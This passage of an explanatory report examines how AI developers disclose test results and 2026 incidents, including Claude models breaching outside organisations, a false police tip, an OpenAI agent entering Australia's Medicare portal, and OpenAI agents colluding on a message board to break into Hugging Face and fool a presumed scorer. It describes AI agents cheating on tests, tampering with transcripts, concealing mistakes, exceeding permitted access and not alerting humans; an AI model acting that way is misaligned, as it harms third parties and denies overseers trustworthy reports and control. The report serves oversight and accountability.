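| Count as correct | 90% |

Astra scores well below the threshold if refusals count as wrong, and above it under either of the other methods. OpenAI reports the first and last scores and bases its conclusion on the last. This is the cautious choice, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, and someone may find a way around the refusal.

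Cheating creates the same difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

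The numbers can differ this much because the time horizon depends on whether the success rate is above or below 50 percent. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 50 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 percent, so the time horizon must be shorter than 50 hours. If the tester leaves out the cheating attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57 percent, so the horizon must be longer than 50 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer still.

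Counting cheating as failure shows how reliably the model does the work as intended, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out is neutral only if the model was no more likely to cheat on hard tasks than on easy ones, which is doubtful. METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are especially uncertain. A developer that published only one of the three figures could badly mislead readers without saying anything false.

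### What other developers publish

Anthropic's cards are known for their length. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz described one as a 150-page book, and in *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" by comparison. The Astra card has more than 50 charts, which makes it harder to criticise as stingy.

Anthropic reports some unfavorable results about its own models. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic said the model was less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models. It also reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly worse than its predecessor at resisting harmful system prompts (system prompts are the standing instructions a business gives a model).

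Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so readers need to check which version a result describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its risk assessment on a comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall and no more worrying than Fable 5. Because of this comparison, any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

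Google and Meta both drew criticism in 2025 for what they failed to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its model card about three weeks later. Meta released Llama 4 in April without a technical report like the one it had published for Llama 3. Mowshowitz complained that in its later card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google listed tests and said it had learned a lot from them, but didn't give the results. He found several instances of the same omission in Anthropic's much longer card.

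Meta has since expanded its written commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, counts 57 new ones in Meta's 2026 version. Meta also joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in giving METR access to its most capable internal models for a joint assessment, according to Charnock and colleagues. Both steps make Meta easier to scrutinise, but neither replaces publishing test results with each model.

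xAI has published five versions of its framework and hasn't explained the changes in any of them. Zhu's study covers the twelve developers that published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Mistral isn't among them, so readers have no such document against which to judge its safety tests.

SemiAnalysis has produced the best count of Chinese developers' safety disclosures. According to The Indian Express, the firm looked at 857 models that nine leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Nine of the 31 had published results by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

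SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for US developers, so the 3.6 percent doesn't show how far behind the Chinese companies are. American companies also publish safety results for only some of their models, and a count going back to 2021 would include many that had none. Counting all releases gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. This is better evidence of a gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish tests in the first two areas and some on the third.

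### Models that cards leave out

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the cards reveal little about models used only internally. These models may help write the code, generate the training data or run the safety tests for the next model. A fault in one of them could affect later models before anyone outside the company knew about it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest four questions that developers could answer without giving away much:

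- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

OpenAI's section on the internal use of Astra answers the third question fairly well. The company encrypted the model's files, tested the model's alignment before allowing internal use, and limited access at first. It also monitors every use of Astra that involves software tools, and the monitoring system can alert staff who are able to stop the work. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet these rules. But the section leaves out how many people used Astra, for how long, how often the monitors raised an alarm, and what share of changes to the training process a human reviewed.

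Anthropic has disclosed some comparable facts about Mythos Preview. Staff used the model widely during the later stages of development, after a 24-hour period of alignment testing, and Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive on average. Because a card describes a model at the time of release and internal use keeps changing, Charnock and colleagues would prefer a separate report at least every 90 days. They admit that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify.

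Shelved models are a bigger gap in disclosure. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The public learned of these failures from the press because OpenAI publishes its system cards when it releases products.

If a company releases only the models that do well in its tests, its cards will describe steadily safer models even if half of those it builds are getting worse. A reader of the Astra card would learn that Astra stays within its authorised limits better than Sol, but not that Astra's planned successor had trouble doing the same. Companies can publish results for unreleased models. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, including its large jump in hacking ability.

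### Whether companies keep their promises

Many promises in AI companies' safety frameworks are too vague or too short-lived for outsiders to check.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

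The grades measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company that wrote little would score badly. But Stelling and colleagues explain that the wording matters because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

Companies also rewrite their promises, often without saying clearly what has changed. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covers, how strongly it binds the company or what happens when a model fails a test. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation of the revision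 would learn about it.

The companies had published an explanation for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's explanation revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general area of the change | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64 percent "silent" changes combines the last two rows, but companies left out 30 percent of changes altogether.

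Across all twelve pairs, about three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half, so the frameworks grew even as many older commitments became weaker. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the 64 percent measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

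Some individual changes are more striking than the averages. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by a doubling in the speed of AI research, but it removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version of its policy left this to OpenAI's discretion, and its list of 12 changes didn't mention this.

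The percentages are less certain than these examples, which anyone can check against the documents. Claude models did much of the initial coding, and the only human reviewer was Zhu, who also designed the study. The models used to check the results often differed from Zhu on whether an explanation revealed a change fully or only partly. These differences affect the 64 percent figure far more than the 30 percent figure. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the 64 percent to 49 percent.

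Marked-up copies that show every edit would solve most of the problem. Anthropic published them for five of the seven revisions to its main framework that Zhu examined, but not for the largest, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic's explanation of that revision left out 27 of its 86 material changes. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has a list of changes covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against the old text.

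## Tracing an incident from occurrence to publication

In 2026, several of the developers' tests and research tasks reached other people's computers. Outsiders can check a developer's account of such an incident more easily than a test score, because the affected party may have its own records.

Four dates show how a developer handled an incident: when it happened, when the developer detected it, when the affected party learned of it and when the public did. The time from occurrence to detection shows how closely the developer was watching its models. The time from detection to notification shows how quickly it warned the people who could limit the damage. Who told the public first also matters, because a company that discloses an incident only after a victim or journalist does may not have intended to disclose it.

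Each date can be ambiguous. The detection date, for example, might be the day a log first recorded something odd or the day an engineer understood it. Anthropic says that on 23 July it first found signs that its models had reached the internet from sealed tests. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before then. According to a follow-up letter from his office, Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

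Notification can mean that the company sent a message or that somebody read it. Anthropic says it notified three organisations on 27 July, but three days later it had reached only two of them.

### The incidents of 2026

In the table, the numbers in brackets count the time since the previous step, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Happened | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Public told | Who spoke first |
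|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reaches outside systems | January | August (about 7 months) | – | September | Anthropic |
| Three Claude models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July (85–114 days for the earliest) | 27 July (3 days) | 30 July (3 days) | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | – | – | 18 September | Wall Street Journal |
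| OpenAI agents edit and probe Wikimedia's sites | Heavy traffic in May, edits undated | – | Wikimedia found it itself | 5 October | Wikimedia |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September (about 4 months after the first) | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (29 days) | 24 September (14 days) | Australian government |
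| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed it itself | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days) | 9 October (2 days) | Philadelphia police |
| Meta's incident | – | – | – | By mid-September | – |

The dates vary in reliability. Those for the incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are the most reliable because they come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. Most reports give the delay before notification as 84 days, but they count from 18 June, a US date, to 10 September, an Australian date. If both dates are in Australian time, the delay is 83 days.

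*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives Anthropic's own dates for the three breaches. It gives only the month of the earliest, so the detection delay for that breach can only be estimated as a range. Casar's letter places another of the three, which involved an unreleased research model, in June. If that is right, Anthropic took between 24 and 53 days to find it.

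The police say Anthropic contacted them about the false tip on 7 October, while a footnote in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a repost of a hostile commentary by the financial site ZeroHedge, notes both dates. The discrepancy is small and could be innocent, since the police also met the company on the 8th. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that the police issued a press release on the morning of 9 October, and Anthropic's report followed later that day.

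Anthropic's report described the visa incident without naming the agency. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that a State Department spokesman confirmed the number of applications, and Hoefer dates them to May and August. The White House says that in late September Anthropic discovered its misuse of government websites.

The evidence for the Gemini and Meta rows is much weaker. Freedom Bunker says the Gemini breaches happened in May, during a hacking exercise run by an outside company, and that the public learned of them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal contacted Google. By that account, the delay was 110 to 140 days, but it's unclear how long Google took to find the breaches and how long it then knew about them without disclosing them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentions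 only in passing that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported incidents "months after the fact", which is too vague to calculate a delay.

### Slow detection and slow notification

In the cases with enough dates to measure the delay, most of it passed before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police 81 days after the incident, and detection took 72 of those days. OpenAI told the Australian government after 83 days, and detection took 54. For the earliest of Anthropic's three breaches, detection took at least 85 of 88 days.

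The developers already had records of these events but hadn't searched them. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests two days later and identified all three breaches the next day. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review of past activity. The detection delays therefore mostly show how long each company took to decide to look. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the break-in, the reviews might have started much later.

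Detection can be much faster when testers expect problems. According to Freedom Bunker, the UK AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised actions by AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Mythos 5, in tests between 25 and 28 July and reported them on 4 August.

Affected parties often don't notice either. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected its models. The Australian government also missed the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In Philadelphia, a spam filter stopped the false tip, but the police learned its source only when Anthropic told them. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a company's agents have done nothing wrong.

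The Medicare case is the clearest example of slow notification. An OpenAI research agent was running without the usual safeguards while looking into medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI learned of the flaw.

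Australian officials were responsible for some of the later delay. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. The head of information security at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. A gap between notification and publication can therefore result from the affected party's wishes, so it isn't good evidence that the company was hiding something.

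Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company should have been "a lot faster", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He also noted the difficulty that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear from the company, while others want to know at once. OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, so some early alarms would presumably have been false. But that can't explain much of the 29 days if OpenAI had already documented the incident by 12 August. It could have sent a short warning and added the details later.

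Anthropic's notifications were quicker. Three days after identifying the incidents, a period that included a weekend, it told the organisations it had breached. It took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, and said it had shared the finding as soon as its technical review was done. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable", though only about a ninth of it came after Anthropic discovered the tip.

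### When the affected party investigates

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems after reports that OpenAI's agents had used other public wikis to communicate, without waiting for a developer to contact it. The Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) doesn't mention a warning from OpenAI.

The foundation found edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents, almost all of them in test areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly so the agents could fetch data from other sites through it. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking service in the same way. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

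The agents also made millions of automated requests. The foundation wrote that this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its data services in May. News coverage sometimes made the link sound stronger. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reported the foundation as saying that the agents seemed to have triggered the outage. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI thanked the foundation for its findings and said they were analysing the activity together, but OpenAI had not independently verified the connection.

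An affected party's account has weaknesses too. Wikimedia could see what happened on its own servers but had to infer that OpenAI's agents were responsible, which it described as difficult. OpenAI has the agents' transcripts and could settle the question. The two sets of records together would be much better evidence than either organization's statement.

### What Anthropic found when it kept looking

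Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have gained internet access. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the three breaches. The tests were hacking exercises in which the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

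In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It carried on after recognising the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

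Anthropic attributed the breaches more to faulty test arrangements than to misaligned models, and saw the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. The first claim is plausible because the company had given the models false information about their surroundings, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had better information. Anthropic warned that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better.

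A much larger search then turned up a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, during a test built by the same partner. In its first review, Anthropic had evidently either left out this run or failed to recognise the incident. The July report established only that Anthropic had found three such incidents in the runs it checked, though a reader could reasonably have concluded that there were only three in total.

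The July review of hacking tests that should have been offline wouldn't have found the false police tip, because the tip came from a different kind of test. Claude sent it five days before the review began. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips, so the model made up a sighting and submitted it. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and destructive actions, among other things, but not submitting forms.

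Anthropic published that case on 9 October, in a report that groups unintended actions into four types. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* names three: exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms, and bypassing restrictions to get public data. The fourth was using link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses the models could open. Anthropic had set the limit to prevent a type of attack.

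The individual cases differ a good deal in seriousness:

- Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's public scientific tool and used it to run its calculation on the university's server.
- The visa applications came from an unreleased model whose practice form had failed to load. All of them were incomplete, and the State Department processed none.
- Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to download map data. It was trying to work out where a photograph had been taken.
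- Several models used the link-shortening services. The operator of one service noticed and contacted Anthropic.

Unlike the July cases, most of these happened in tests that Anthropic deliberately ran on the live internet, and some happened during ordinary work inside the company, so closing an accidental connection would not have prevented them. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic removed live internet access from all its internal tests until it could show that new monitoring catches such behaviour. Bloomberg reported only restrictions on "some types" of access.

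Anthropic said the effects were minimal, while the White House described the same events as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic was describing the damage and the White House the conduct. Anthropic didn't name the outside organisations, saying some had asked it not to, so readers can confirm only the cases in which an affected party chose to speak.

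The newsletter AI Central argues that press coverage has made such incidents seem worse than they were, since a spam filter caught the tip and nobody reports the many tasks that go well. This is a reasonable point about severity, but it is harder to apply to frequency because the developers haven't published figures that would allow a comparison across all their agents' work. The figure of six runs out of 141,006 comes closest, but it covers one type of test and only the incidents Anthropic recognised at the time.

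### OpenAI's deadlines for publishing

In early September, after press reports about its agents' behaviour on public websites, OpenAI promised a reporting standard. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six incident reports. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. It had often waited to report cases until it could combine several, or had put them in a system card.

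The six reports cover models that concealed mistakes and models that wrote their own instructions into summaries of their work. In one test, a model had to cite publicly available data. When it couldn't find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that. In another case, agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

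OpenAI said it had observed all six cases in the previous six months. The Indian Express dates the false citation to October 2025, 11 months before publication, so OpenAI may not have noticed it until months later. The file-sharing case dates from April 2026. OpenAI also warned that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often models misbehave.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident, and the safety teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets:

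| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed timetable |

The news accounts give the length of each period but not the event that starts it, which could be the incident, an employee's report or the assignment to a track. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 1 April, an employee reports it on 1 July, and the safety team declares it ready for disclosure on Monday 13 July. If the period starts with that decision, OpenAI could publish on 21 July, 111 days after the incident, and still meet its six-day target.

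For the same reason, outsiders can't fully judge whether OpenAI has met its targets. One later disclosure looks prompt under any interpretation of the targets. On Sunday 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, and OpenAI disclosed this on 25 or 26 September. Friday 25 September was the fifth business day after the event. But this is a single case, and it isn't clear that OpenAI handled it under the framework. To check the targets, outsiders would need each report to state when the incident happened, when someone flagged it and when OpenAI assigned it to a track.

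The most serious incidents are likely to have no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as a larger investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach apparently belonged in the same category. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that OpenAI's post of 16 September didn't appear to mention the breach, although the company had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

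There is good reason to treat such cases differently, because if OpenAI had described the flaw in early September, anyone could have tried to exploit it while the portal was still online. OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible" in such cases, but the framework sets no deadline for one. In this case, OpenAI could have withheld the country and the method and announced only that an agent had entered a government system.

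The promise to notify affected parties has a similar loophole. Lehane promised that OpenAI would contact affected organisations immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but he declined to set a time limit. Because OpenAI judges when it is confident, it also decides when the promise takes effect.

The coverage of OpenAI's framework mentions no comparable deadlines at Google, Meta or xAI, and OpenAI wrote that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that US officials have since told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, though this demand is not a commitment by the companies.

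### Reports on product defects

Companies have tended to publish accounts of faulty products faster, largely because the affected people are customers who notice and complain.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and supported their doubts, anger or bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release and published two explanations within about a week. In the second, it said that changes to training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. It also disclosed that it had overridden a warning, which is one of the most useful parts of the account. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its test scores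 and trials with users looked good.

Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs, published in September 2025, reported the scale of the problem more fully. The bugs had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different type of task, and in the worst hour affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic said that its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. The full explanation came about six weeks after the first bug appeared on 5 August.

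xAI had to explain itself in July 2025 after Grok, its chatbot, posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler. It apologised four days later and blamed a change to code outside the model. The change had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok more likely to echo users' extremist posts. xAI identified some of the instructions responsible, but gave no count of the offensive replies. Because Grok had posted them publicly, outsiders could at least read them, which they can't do with an agent's private logs.

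A company can disclose a problem without telling the people it affects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card stated that the model deliberately gave weaker answers to certain requests, but the model gave users no sign of this. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Fable's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, which visibly redirected users to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

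This was a deliberate choice, but a user who received a worse answer couldn't have distinguished it from a bug. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company reversed course two days after the release. Few users would have read the system card, but it gave critics the information they needed to object.

In 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said it had published its failures partly so that other developers would check for similar ones. Anthropic gave the scale of this failure but redacted another incident from the same report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done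 so.

### What a useful incident report contains

Anthropic's 30 July report is a good example to check other reports against, because it covers most of what a reader needs and its gaps are easy to see.

- **Timeline:** The report should give all four dates, along with the time at which the behaviour stopped. Anthropic gave exact dates from the start of its review onwards, but only a month for the earliest breach.
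- **Scale:** Readers need the number of runs, systems and people affected, and a denominator if the company has one. Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006 and 15 systems that ran the malicious package.
- **Cause:** The company should separate what the model did from the faults that allowed it. Anthropic described both the open connection and the way each model reacted to signs that its targets were real.
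- **How the company found it:** The company should state whether a routine alarm, a complaint or a special review brought the incident to light. Anthropic made clear that it had started looking because of OpenAI's announcement.
- **What it searched:** The report should state which records the company examined, over what period, and which it left out. Anthropic gave the number of runs and limited its claim to hacking tests, so the later discoveries didn't make the July report false.
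- **The fix:** A reader should be able to tell which changes the company has already made and how it will test them. In July, Anthropic mostly promised better monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. It gave no test that would show whether they worked.

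## What outside investigators can confirm

For most of these incidents, readers have little evidence beyond the developer's own account. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is better documented because Hugging Face, a team of outside investigators and the company running the agents that broke in have all published accounts.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service, reached the internet through it, and came across login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took, among other things, four private code repositories.

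### The records each party had

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose model was responsible. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. By the end of the month, it had recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server they had used as a base, matched them with its own records, and published a fuller timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The timeline relies on OpenAI's account of what happened inside OpenAI, so it isn't fully independent of that account.

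OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, five weeks after it linked its agents to the breach. The company could search all its surviving logs, including the reasoning its models wrote down as they worked. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, but OpenAI doesn't specify which ones, and it says CrowdStrike was hired to assist its lawyers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a third account released on the same day, reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

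The evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is strong because the two companies' records matched. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and told OpenAI that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

### Where the accounts differ

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
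|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Attackers' commands and its own logs | Its own logs, with the models' reasoning | Transcripts with reasoning, and the message board |
| Who chose them | Hugging Face, from what it could recover | OpenAI | OpenAI at first, then a search like one the investigators had proposed |
| Time taken | About two weeks for the fuller timeline | Five weeks | Six days on site |
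| Number of agents | Refers to "the agent" | No count | About 1,200 on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Agents' motive | To steal the test's solutions | To find the solutions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
| Tampering with records | – | Never reached the logs its graders or monitors see | Small trials altered about 7% of transcripts |

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the answers. This was a reasonable guess, because the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to contain ExploitGym-style challenges and solutions. But Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify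 anyone who had cheated. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

OpenAI's report also describes attempts to trick the scorer, but it presents the attack itself as a search for solutions. The difference affects how to prevent another incident, because a developer can stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers out of reach. Agents that try to deceive whatever checks their work could cause trouble in almost any test.

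More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace joined in. The investigators concluded that the agents knew the activity was outside their task and unethical. They found between three and six agents that had thought of alerting a human, but none did. The figure of 700 agents is approximate because an AI model did the counting and included agents that only helped to prepare the attack.

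OpenAI's and the investigators' statements about tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors read. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had disguised a command or its result. The disguises were all small trials and easy to spot. OpenAI may have missed them, or its graders and monitors may read different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators.

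OpenAI and the investigators agree that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The investigators based their conclusion on the transcripts.

### What still rests on OpenAI's word

The most damaging facts about OpenAI come from its own report. In late May, staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were communicating through the internal service, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so it rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later. Axios reported these missed signals under the headline *OpenAI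 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI detected the breach itself on 19 or 20 July, but it had caught the behaviour behind it at least three weeks earlier.

The outside team couldn't check any of this. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records it supplied dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its planned fixes and the events of 19 July, when agents broke into more of its own infrastructure.

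OpenAI had little reason to invent the missed warnings, but its reassuring claims call for more caution. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The second claim comes from preliminary experiments, which the report attributes to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to the set-up of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the report before publication and weren't asked to confirm its claims.

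### What makes an outside check worth having

Investigators need to know whether they have seen all the relevant records. OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts, then 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set turned out to contain only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The final set came from a simpler search for every ExploitGym agent that had used the message board.

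The investigators then tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They found the agent for 99. With one miss in 100, missing agents could plausibly have written as much as 5 percent of the messages, which is low enough for most of the investigators' conclusions. But the board's contents also came from OpenAI, which copied them on 20 July, a day after agents became able to delete entries. The investigators think deletion is unlikely but can't rule it out.

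OpenAI originally planned for the investigation to take two days. The investigators discovered the successful tampering, one of their main findings, only on their third visit. Even six days was too short to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so the team left most of the reading to AI agents. The agents made mistakes, and in one case played down plainly malicious behaviour. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face had used an unrelated model, GLM-5.2, for its analysis, because commercial models refused to process the attack data.

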